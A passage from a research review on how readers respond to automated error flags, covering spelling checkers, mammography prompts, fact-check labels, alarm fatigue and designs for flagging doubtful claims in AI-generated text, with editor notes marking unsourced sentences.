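The San Mateo Daily Journal reported totals for 33 undergraduates, apparently about half of the same sample. Those with higher verbal scores averaged five errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals appear to combine all three kinds of item. The totals with the checker exceed the 15 items in the letter, so they may include new mistakes that students made while editing. If these students edited the same letter, the checker's misses can account for at most five of the 11 extra errors in the higher-scoring group, so its bad advice may have caused more errors than its misses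 did.

Galletta said that some people had come to trust such software too much, which fits the inference explanation. But students who moved from one coloured line to the next and then stopped would have produced the same results, so the experiment can't show whether the cause was inference or attention.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software puts marks, called prompts, on places in a mammogram that may show cancer. A reader, who may be a radiologist or a trained radiographer, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what readers did when the software missed a cancer (*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, 2004). They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. In nine of these, the software had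 put no prompts on the images, and in the other 11 it had put them only in the wrong places.

Twenty readers judged the cases with the prompts. They performed so badly that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts, to find out whether the cases themselves were hard. The table shows how often each group recalled the woman.

| Type of case | Recalled, with prompts | Recalled, without prompts |
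|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some prompts | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 6% | 12% |

The differences for both kinds of missed cancer were statistically significant. Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the films, so Alberdi and colleagues repeated the comparison without six that experienced readers considered almost impossible to find. Readers using the prompting tool recalled 33% of the remaining cancers on images where it gave no prompts, compared with 54% for readers who worked alone. Where it put prompts only in the wrong place, they recalled 55%, compared with 67% for those working alone.

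The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers without prompts recalled more women in every category. For women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, the gap was nine points and not statistically significant. A correct prompt is unlikely to make readers miss a cancer, so this gap may reflect a general difference between the groups. Subtracting it from the other gaps leaves about four points for cancers with prompts in the wrong place and 16 for cancers with no prompts.

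#### Attention or inference

Two findings suggest that readers took the lack of prompts as a sign that the woman was healthy. First, the harm was greater where there were no prompts than where they were in the wrong place, which is the opposite of what we would expect if prompts did harm by drawing attention away from the cancer. Second, the researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, so many readers had probably already looked at the area with the cancer.

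Alberdi and colleagues think either explanation, or both, could be right. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no prompts. Others may have noticed something ambiguous and decided against a recall because the software hadn't marked it. The cancers without prompts were also harder to recognise, which gave readers more doubtful signs to dismiss, so the larger drop for these cases doesn't show which explanation is right.

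All 20 readers had reason to trust the software because they had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. A text checker could mislead readers in the same way if it worked well on the reports they were used to but much worse on a new subject.

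Relying on the absence of prompts also had a benefit, since readers who used the software wrongly called back fewer healthy women whose images had no prompts. Alberdi and colleagues note that this reliance may be rational, because the software put so many prompts on healthy images that the absence of prompts could be more informative than a prompt.

#### Results in larger studies

In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without prompts. The prompts had no significant overall effect on how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they cleared. Yet a reader's decisions with and without prompts differed in 28% of cases, perhaps partly because experts often change their minds on a second look. AuntMinnieEurope reported that a later analysis found both helpful and harmful effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Reporting only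 the total number of errors found in an experiment on flags could similarly hide losses on unflagged errors.

According to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, Joshua Fenton of the University of California at Davis and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammograms to see what happened when screening centres adopted the software. False positives rose after it arrived, and biopsies increased by 20%. Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disputed the findings and criticised the study's design, but that prominent ones agreed that misuse of the software was a worry. The results show the harm from false prompts, but not how many unprompted cancers radiologists missed.

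The software in these studies is now about 20 years old. In the Swedish MASAI trial of a newer system, AI support increased the number of cancers detected. That is a good reason not to assume that marks do harm overall, but it doesn't show that readers searched unmarked areas as carefully as before. If a system marks more cancers, the total can rise even if readers find fewer of the ones it misses.

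### False headlines without a warning

Facebook began adding warnings to some false news stories in December 2016. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so many false stories appear without a warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make the others more believable. The title is their name for this effect.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings. The rest saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw no warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. In the other group, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. That group also rated unmarked true headlines as slightly more accurate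 than people who saw no warnings did. The implied truth effect was statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.01 on this scale.

The effect was larger in the second experiment, which used a more obvious warning and a different question. The researchers asked 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw "FALSE" stamped in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. That group would have considered sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines and 16.1% of the stamped ones. The group that saw no stamps would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines.

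A third group also saw the word "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. They were willing to share 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines, slightly less than the group that saw no stamps. When only false headlines had stamps, 38% of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, compared with 16% when true headlines had stamps too.

These results suggest that participants inferred that unmarked headlines had been checked, rather than paying less attention to them. Participants had to answer a question about every headline, so they couldn't skip the unmarked ones, and the effect disappeared when the stamps made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

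#### Later tests

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate nine headlines, six of them false. Two groups saw tags on four of the false headlines. Compared with people who saw no tags, those who saw "Disputed" tags rated the untagged false headlines 0.02 points higher on a four-point scale, and those who saw "Rated false" tags rated them 0.04 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the effect in Pennycook's first experiment was only about 0.03 points on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. Their results are compatible with both the implied truth effect and no effect.

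Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles. It lowered ratings of untagged false headlines by 0.08 points and of true headlines by 0.12. A general warning might therefore counteract the implied truth effect but also somewhat reduce trust in accurate statements.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Their main labels only identified headlines as AI-generated. Readers who see no such label might infer that a person wrote the headline, but they have no reason to think that anyone checked it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how marks from a fact check affect unmarked statements.

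#### How much a missing flag should reassure

Pennycook and colleagues also show with a mathematical model that careful reasoning can produce the effect. If fact-checkers may have looked at a headline and would probably have marked it if it were false, a missing mark is some evidence that it is true. In their second experiment, half of all the headlines were true, but in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true. People were right to trust the unmarked headlines more as a group, but they couldn't tell which four were false, so they trusted those more too.

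The same reasoning applies to flags. Suppose 3% of a report's claims are unsupported and the checker has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Only about 0.7% of the unflagged claims are then unsupported, so a reader can reasonably trust them. With the research reports in which 27% of the tested claims were unsupported, and the checker that caught only a quarter of those, about 22% of the unflagged claims would be unsupported, and the lack of a flag should give readers little reassurance. The two cases would look much the same to a reader who doesn't know how good the checker is.

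Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings raise average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines have one. Their second experiment gives nearly the same threshold for sharing. A "FALSE" stamp lowered willingness to share by 13.7 points and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4, so the effects cancel out when about 32% of false headlines have stamps. A checker that flags 25% of unsupported statements would fall below that threshold. The comparison is loose, though, because people may infer less from a missing mark if they know that most items went unchecked.

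#### Why reports may differ from headlines

Marking true headlines solved the problem in the experiment because every "TRUE" stamp was correct. A checker that marks supported claims would also mark some unsupported ones, because when it misses an error, it has often wrongly judged the claim to be supported. The "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%, and a similar boost for an unsupported claim would do harm. Approving marks could still help readers notice sentences that the checker never examined, since those would have no mark of either kind.

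A report also has a single writer, whereas the headlines came from many publishers. A warning on one headline is little evidence about another publisher's honesty. But a flag on the bridge's closure suggests that the AI system that wrote the paragraph makes things up, so readers have reason to doubt the inspection interval too. Flags in a report could therefore make readers more suspicious of unflagged claims, an effect the headline experiments couldn't have detected.

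### Unmarked errors in machine-written text

The experiments on translation and dictation also scored unmarked errors separately. The table shows their results beside those for mammograms. The last column divides the share of unmarked errors found when marks were shown by the share of those same errors found without marks, so 1.00 would mean that showing marks made no difference to how many of them were found.

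| Task | Unmarked errors found, marks shown | Same kind of errors found, no marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, planted errors | 36% | 39% | 0.92 |
| Dictated text | 71% | 82% | 0.87 |
| Mammograms, prompts in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 0.80 |
| Mammograms, no prompts | 21% | 46% | 0.46 |

The losses for text are smaller than those for mammograms and could be due to chance. The study of programmers showed no clear loss either. But some people who used U-Lens, the interface for long AI answers, skipped the unmarked sentences.

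These ratios give a rough range for u. A reader who finds 25% of subtle errors alone, as in Nahar's 2024 experiment, would find between 12% and 23% of the errors that the checker missed. Suppose the checker catches 39% of errors, as estimated for the cardiology checker, and the reader acts on 60% of the correct flags. Total detection would then be between 30% and 37%, compared with 25% without flags. Flags would help even at the bottom of this range because the reader finds few errors alone, so relying on flags could make them miss only a few of those.

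Flags could lower detection much more for an expert who finds 80% of errors without them. With the same ratios, u would be between 37% and 74%. Even if the expert acted on 92% of the correct flags, as people did with dictated text, total detection would be between 58% and 81%. Flags from this checker would raise detection by one percentage point at best and lower it by more than 20 at worst. In Galletta's experiment, too, the stronger students lost their advantage on the errors that the spelling checker missed.

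The evidence for both the lowest and highest ratios is weak. The lowest comes from groups that the researchers did not assign at random, and from software that had suddenly become much less reliable. The highest comes from only three planted errors and a handful of translators. Participants in these experiments had to make a decision about every film, correct a whole text or search a short paragraph for errors. But someone reading a 200-claim report for its content can skip most of the unflagged sentences, so the loss of attention could be greater than any of these experiments would show.

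<!-- Note for the editor: no source was available for Lehman and colleagues (2015), so that study is left out. The sentence on the result of the MASAI trial rests only on the commissioning brief. It needs a source, and an account of how that system differed from the older software. The search for 2025–2026 experiments that score unflagged errors in generated text was not completed, so their absence here does not mean that none exist. -->

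## Do readers stop responding when flags are frequent or often wrong?

The estimates of detection so far treat a, the share of correctly flagged errors that a reader acts on, as if it never changed. It may well fall as readers see more flags, particularly if many of them are wrong. People call this "warning fatigue", but the term covers several problems. Suppose that someone who has used a checker for months ignores the flag on the Harrow Bridge's closure. Any of these could be the reason:

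- The reader looked up many earlier flags, found most of them wrong and no longer believes them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.
- The reader has seen the same coloured underline so often that it no longer catches the eye, even though the earlier flags were mostly right. This is habituation.
- The reader notices the flag and believes it, but the report has 60 flags and is due in an hour. This is overload.

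A more accurate checker would reduce distrust, but readers could still get used to seeing its flags. Changing how flags look might slow this habituation, but it wouldn't make readers believe them. Readers who are overloaded need fewer flags or more time to check them.

None of the experiments on generated text described above followed readers for days or weeks to see whether they responded less to flags. Evidence about fatigue comes mainly from studies of alarms, radar screens and software warnings.

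### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) introduced the distinction between compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (assuming that all is well without one). Ideally, compliance would depend only on precision, the share of flags that are right, and reliance only on the share of unflagged claims that are supported. A reader who keeps finding false flags would then respond to fewer flags but trust unflagged claims as much as before.

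Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. Their technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, became a journal article in 2007. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one, so 56% of its alarms were right. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and participants knew which kind of mistake to expect.

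False alarms did more harm than missed faults. Students whose alarm often went off when nothing was wrong were slower and less accurate at spotting faults than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed faults did about as well as those with no alarm.

Participants still accepted 93% of the true alarms despite the false ones. People without an alarm spotted the same faults in 0.9 seconds, but participants with one took 1.7 seconds to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms.

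False alarms affected reliance too. The group with false alarms controlled the ball worse than the students without an alarm, even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer one possible explanation: false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people conclude that the aid is unreliable in every way. With text, this could partly offset the harm, because a reader who loses faith in a checker may read the unflagged sentences more carefully and find more of the errors it missed.

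The students whose alarm missed most faults found 95% of the faults it missed. The mammogram readers, who had not been told that their software was missing far more cancers than usual, did much worse. Knowing about an aid's misses may therefore protect people from relying on it too much, although the students' vigilance made them worse at controlling the ball. Each group had only eight people, and other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms affect reliance at all.

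### The 70% figure

In an influential 2007 analysis, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an aid must be right more than 70% of the time to improve performance, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%. They combined 16 studies in which people worked with and without imperfect aids, and scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's accuracy. The estimate is the point where that line crosses from harm to benefit.

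Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, nine of them from the original set. The crossing point was 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and without them there would be no crossing point. Both came from the same research group, and one was the gauge experiment.

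Rein and colleagues' table of results also suggests when imperfect aids do harm. In both harmful cases, participants had several tasks to do at once. In the seven studies where people had only the aided task, every comparison favoured the aid, though not always significantly. Someone whose job is to check a report is in much the same position as the people in those seven studies, but a person reading it for its content has another task competing for their attention.

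The 70% figure is the share of all cases that an aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert, not the share of its alerts that are right. In a report with six unsupported claims out of 200, the checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity classifies about 90% of the claims correctly, well above the threshold, but only about 20% of its flags are right.

Rein and colleagues had the same problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software met their threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, but not when they counted none of those pairs.

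Precision did not predict whether an aid helped. In one artificial search task, only 23% of alerts were right, but students did much better with them than without. The alerts caught 75% of the targets. Based on the published rates, about 9% of the items were targets. Someone checking a report with few unsupported claims would face similar odds, although a student can probably dismiss a false alert in a picture faster than a reader can look up a claim.

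### Checking, following and ignoring

People who distrust an alarm can check it instead of ignoring it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from 22 studies of people multitasking with an imperfect aid. As precision rose, people checked fewer alarms and followed more of them without checking. Above a precision of roughly 70%, they followed alarms without checking more often than they checked them. This figure is similar to the earlier one but measures something else, and the data on checking came from only three studies.

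Schuler then tracked how people's responses changed over 100 trials. Each of 125 students had ten seconds per trial to control a moving target with a joystick and decide whether any of four images showed a threat. An alarm advised them, and they could switch screens to check the images. The alarm had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity in all five groups. Its precision differed only because the share of trials with a threat ranged from 10% to 50% between groups. The precision of flags varies with the base rate of unsupported claims in the same way.

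The table shows how participants responded to alarms in the first 25 trials and the last 25.

| Precision | Followed without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

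When most alarms were wrong, people learned to ignore many of them, but they still checked more than half. Participants varied widely. By the end, six of the 25 in the 18% group were ignoring at least nine in ten alarms, while ten were checking at least nine in ten. The rate at which people ignored alarms had mostly levelled off in this group by the halfway point, but it was still rising in the 33% group in the last quarter.

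Ignoring an alarm can be sensible. Schuler sets out a rule, proposed by Yang, for when an alert is worth checking. In its simplest form, checking is better than ignoring if

**precision > cost of a check / value of catching a real error**

In the experiment, participants lost about four points on the joystick task each time they checked an alarm, and they earned at most five for a correct answer about a threat. Checking would therefore have been better than ignoring only if at least about 79% of alarms were right. Participants who learned to ignore rare threats were moving towards the best policy, because those who kept checking were losing points.

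Readers of a report may find flags worth checking even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a lookup takes two minutes. If the reader would spend 20 minutes to avoid one error, checking is worthwhile when more than 10% of flags are right. If the reader would spend only five minutes, more than 40% must be right. Equally accurate flags may therefore be worth checking in a discharge summary but not in a holiday itinerary.

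People can also respond to alerts too much. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students doing a visual detection task kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students had to judge. A flag on the words of a sentence is similar, so readers may keep stopping at flags they have good reason to distrust.

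The experiments on marked text also don't clearly show that false alarms make readers respond less to flags. People checking dictated text found nearly all the underlined errors, even though most of the underlined words were correct. The clinicians reviewing AI summaries may have distrusted the flags, but that trial was too small to establish whether they did.

### False alerts in air traffic control

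*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities, from software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close. Ignoring a true alert could be fatal, but 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

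About 53% of the controllers' alerts were right, nearly the same precision as the alarm that slowed the students down. The controllers probably responded differently because they watch the aircraft anyway. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared, so many of the alerts concerned problems they were already solving. The students had to look away from another task to read the gauge.

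The comparison covers only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts. Precision can be far lower than 53%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. Since they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, the figures can't show whether nuisance alerts cause people to ignore real ones.

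A translator with the original text open works somewhat like a controller, reading every sentence whether or not it has a flag, and so may miss little by distrusting the flags. Distrust is riskier for a reader who skims a report and stops only at the flags, because that reader isn't checking every sentence anyway.

### Getting used to the sight of a warning

People can respond less to a warning each time they see it, even if every warning is right. This is called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

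Weaker brain activity doesn't prove that people ignore a warning, and one session can't show whether their attention recovers overnight. A five-day study by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), found that habituation continued across a working week and that warnings that changed kept their advantage throughout. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), attention partly recovered from one day to the next when people saw no warnings in between, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Four versions of a warning were enough to hold people's attention significantly better.

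In a field experiment reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked how often users heeded warnings about the permissions that mobile apps requested. Adherence fell substantially over three weeks among people who saw standard warnings. It fell much more slowly among those whose warnings changed appearance, and was still high at the end. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate, so distrust learned from false alarms is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

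Readers might begin to ignore flags more slowly than these warnings, because each flag marks a different sentence. But a single report can contain dozens of flags, and someone who reads such reports every day could see hundreds in a week. Varying the flags' appearance to keep them noticeable is also harder, because colours often have a meaning. If orange means that a source conflicts with the claim, a checker can't turn the same flag blue the next day.

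Repetition doesn't make people ignore every warning equally. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that browser warnings differed greatly in how often users ignored them. These warnings also differ in design and in the danger they describe, so users won't necessarily heed the least frequent ones most.

### More alerts than time

Readers can run out of time even when they notice every flag and trust the checker. On a report of 200 claims, the checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises about 24 flags, of which about five are correct. At two minutes each, checking them all takes 48 minutes, or nearly ten minutes per error found. The more sensitive setting described earlier raises 64 flags to find all six errors. Checking those takes more than two hours, or about 21 minutes per error.

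A reader with only 20 minutes can look up ten of the 24 flags and would, on average, find two of the five errors. If they start at the top of the report, they won't get to the flagged errors near the end. Ranking or capping the flags could help readers use that time better.

Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which shows alerts about drug interactions, allergies and doses that they can override. Prescribers who receive more alerts tend to accept fewer of them, although studies of alert frequency have conflicting results. In a 2018 systematic review of how often these alerts are right, Carli lists low clinical relevance among the reported causes of alert fatigue, which suggests that distrust contributes to it as well as overload.

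A doctor can be right to override a drug-interaction alert. The doctor may already have planned blood tests to watch for the interaction, or the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. A high override rate could therefore mean that doctors ignore good alerts, or that they correctly reject poor ones.

Override rates for flags are ambiguous in the same way. A reader who checked all 24 flags and judged each one correctly would dismiss 19 of them, an override rate of 79%. A reader who ignored every flag would have a rate of 100%. With the more sensitive setting, the careful reader would dismiss 58 of 64 flags, or 91%, which is even harder to distinguish from ignoring them all. A study of flag fatigue therefore has to record which flags readers dismiss and whether they checked the source first.

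### Flags in a long report

Whether readers stop responding to flags probably depends on the kind of report. In Huang's test of research reports, 27% of claims were unsupported. At that rate, about 79% of the best checker's flags would be right. That is more reliable than any alarm in Schuler's experiment, so readers would have little reason to ignore the flags. They might instead delete flagged sentences without checking them, and about one in five of those deletions would remove a supported claim.

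At a base rate of 3%, about 23% of the same checker's flags would be right. That accuracy falls between the alarm accuracies for two groups in Schuler's experiment, which ended up ignoring 36% and 28% of alarms without checking. If readers ignored 36% of flags and handled the rest correctly, they would catch 64% of the flagged errors (a = 0.64). Suppose also that readers find 25% of errors when the text has no flags, and that readers with flags find 12% of the errors the checker misses. With 80% sensitivity, total detection would be about 54%, more than double the unaided rate. At the 39% sensitivity estimated for the cardiology checker, it would be about 32%.

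Flags could therefore survive a fair amount of fatigue. Rearranging the earlier formula for detection shows that they help as long as

**a > (b − (1 − s)·u) / s**

where b is the unaided detection rate, s is the checker's sensitivity and u is the share of missed errors that the reader still finds. For this reader, a would have to fall below about 28% with the stronger checker, or 45% with the weaker one, before flags did more harm than good. Some readers may pass those points. A quarter of the participants in Schuler's lowest-precision group were ignoring nearly every alarm after less than 20 minutes of trials, and regular users of a checker would have months to reach the same state.

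Those participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas readers of a report learn whether a flag was right only if they check it. Readers who stop checking because most flags were wrong in reports with few unsupported statements may carry that habit over to a report on an unfamiliar subject where most flags are right, and they would be unlikely to notice the change.

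<!-- Note for the editor: no page on Akhawe and Felt (2013) was available. The sentence on their finding rests only on the commissioning brief and needs a source and figures. No page gave override rates for drug-safety alerts or the share of overrides that were clinically justified, so these are missing. The sentence saying that prescribers who receive more alerts accept fewer of them rests on an excerpt marked as background only. The account of Wickens and Dixon (2007) comes from Rein and colleagues. No study following readers of flagged AI text over days or weeks was among the pages supplied, but nothing shows how thorough the search was. -->

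## Which designs of flag change what readers do?

The designers of a checker decide how many flags to show, in what order, how much text each one covers, and its appearance and wording. Most research on these choices asks people which design they like or trust. A few experiments also recorded what people checked or believed, and those results don't always match people's opinions of the designs.

### A short list of doubtful points

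A reader without time to check every flag would do better to start with the most doubtful ones. *U-Lens* describes an interface meant to make this easy by listing the doubtful points in a long AI answer beside the text, with the most doubtful at the top. A point can be a word, a sentence, a longer passage or two statements that seem to conflict. Clicking on a point opens a card that explains what might be wrong, for example that the answer may have confused two places, and suggests a way to check.

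Most of these marks are confidence cues, not flags from a checker. The software estimates how doubtful a piece of text is from signals such as the probabilities the model gave its words. The researchers trained this estimator on 7,059 pieces of text that GPT-5.4 had labelled using web searches, but the estimator doesn't search the web while someone is reading.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested the interface on biographies, historical events and scientific explanations written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They imagined having to check each answer before passing it to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask an AI model, rely on their own knowledge or put off a decision. Everyone checked one answer with the ranked list and another with a simpler version that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

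| Measure | Ranked list | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims without errors, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements of the claims checked | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Total time, in minutes | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| Time per check, in minutes | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. But that measure probably understates the benefit of the ranked list, because it counts a correct judgement about a sound claim the same as recognising an error. The published averages fit 16 participants rather than 18, which would make 80 checks with each version. With the ranked list, 78 checks were of errors and 2 were of sound claims. People judged 58 of the 80 correctly, so they recognised 56 to 58 errors. With the sentence labels, 52 checks were of errors and 28 were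 of sound claims. People judged 50 correctly, so they recognised 22 to 50 errors. They therefore recognised between 6 and 36 more errors with the list.

Even with the list directing them to errors and a way to look them up, people failed to recognise about a quarter of the errors they checked.

The list may also have been less accurate than it looks. GPT-5.4 helped both to label the training examples and to identify the errors in the test answers. If it wrongly treats some kinds of claim as errors, the list could have led people to check those claims, and the experiment would have counted those checks as useful. A researcher reviewed the errors by hand, which should have limited this problem.

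A more serious limitation is that no participant read an answer without cues. The experiment shows that the ranked list worked better than sentence labels, but not that it worked better than plain text. Some participants said the labels marked too many sentences as doubtful, which may have wasted people's time.

#### Was it the order?

The two versions differed in the number of marks, the amount of text each mark covered, their order and the explanations, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The order may have mattered least. One participant mentioned a list of 12 points. If most lists were about that long, points opened at random would have had an average rank of 6.5. The actual average was 6.0, and the first point people opened had an average rank of 5.4. They opened about ten points each, so they looked at most of the list without working down from the top. Yet 16 of the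 18 participants said they used the list, its scores or the highlights to decide where to look first. A short list may therefore help even when readers largely ignore its order.

Seventeen participants said the explanation cards helped them see what was in doubt, but eight said the cards had too much text or were repetitive. Participants used the recommended method in 43 of 90 checks. Some who ignored it still found the card useful for deciding what to ask or search for.

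#### What a short list leaves out

Limiting the number of flags leaves more errors unflagged. One participant said they would never check an unflagged sentence for factual errors, but another spent extra time searching the unflagged text for problems the list had missed. Six worried that jumping between flags gave them a fragmented view of the answer.

The researchers didn't measure how many unmarked errors readers missed, so readers may have saved the six and a half minutes partly by reading less. Reading less may help someone who needs to check five facts, but perhaps not someone who needs to understand the whole report.

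### Colour on every phrase or only on doubtful ones

An interface can colour the whole text to show which parts seem sound and which doubtful, or it can colour only the doubtful parts. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, asked 104 employees of a large technology company to compare these designs. The researchers wrote a one-sentence answer about Beyoncé's films, with roughly half the information wrong, and showed it beside a correct source.

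Participants first saw the answer without marks. They then saw it in three styles: coloured throughout on a scale from red to green, coloured only where the score was low, and with a numerical score on each part. Each style had two versions, one with scores for whole phrases and one with scores for individual words or terms.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same experiment in more detail, and adds a new one with another 104 employees of the company, IBM. The new participants saw an answer to either a medical or a human resources question. In both experiments, people rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy.

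| Display | Beyoncé answer | Medical or HR answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Scores on phrases | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Every word coloured | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Only doubtful words coloured | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Scores on words | 4.32 | 3.57 |

People in the later experiment ranked colour on every phrase first among the seven displays. In both experiments, people trusted the AI system more with this display than with plain text. According to the paper's abstract, they also found it easier to check the answer's accuracy, but that difference was statistically significant only for the Beyoncé answer. People did not find checking significantly easier with colour on every phrase than with colour on only the doubtful ones in either experiment.

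Compared with plain text, colouring every word separately made checking seem easier in the Beyoncé experiment but harder in the later one. Do and colleagues suggest that the later experiment had too many marks. The Beyoncé answer had ten marked words or terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the HR answer 39. A full report would have hundreds, so a design that people liked on one sentence might be tiring to read over several pages.

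Neither experiment measured whether people found more errors. Participants rated the answer's accuracy only once, before they saw any colours, and then read the same text again in each display. Most already doubted it, with 87 of the 104 people in the Beyoncé experiment and 91 of the 104 in the later one rating its accuracy at or below the midpoint. The researchers created the scores by hand or by comparing the text with a correct version, so the ratings don't show how people would respond to a checker that makes ordinary mistakes.

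Higher trust may not be a good thing when the system has just given a half-wrong answer. People may have trusted it more because it showed its errors. Do and colleagues think the colours helped people trust the system to the right degree, because trust rose among those who had doubted the answer and fell among those who had believed it. However, people whose first ratings are unusually high or low tend to give less extreme ones the next time anyway. Also, only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other had believed the answer.

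In the SUV experiment, which measured what people chose, red and green marks did only slightly better than red marks alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance. There is therefore no good behavioural evidence that colouring everything works better or worse than colouring only the doubtful parts.

The choice of colour also depends mostly on opinion and accessibility. Do and colleagues acknowledge that a red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind readers. A related IBM study used blue for sound text and orange for doubtful text, because people in a small preliminary study associated orange with something being wrong.

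### Removing doubtful claims

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) examined whether readers need to see the doubtful text at all. Do and Geyer gave 148 IBM employees ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. The biographies averaged 34 claims, of which 43% were wrong. Human annotators had already labelled each claim, so the experiment simulated a checker that made no mistakes.

Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. After each biography, they judged whether a statement taken from the original text was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page before deciding.

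| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Wikipedia page opened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Sound parts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 56% |

People judged significantly more statements correctly when the researchers removed the doubtful parts or made them vague than when they highlighted those parts. But neither method was significantly better than plain text. People also rated the AI system as more trustworthy with these two versions than with any of the other three.

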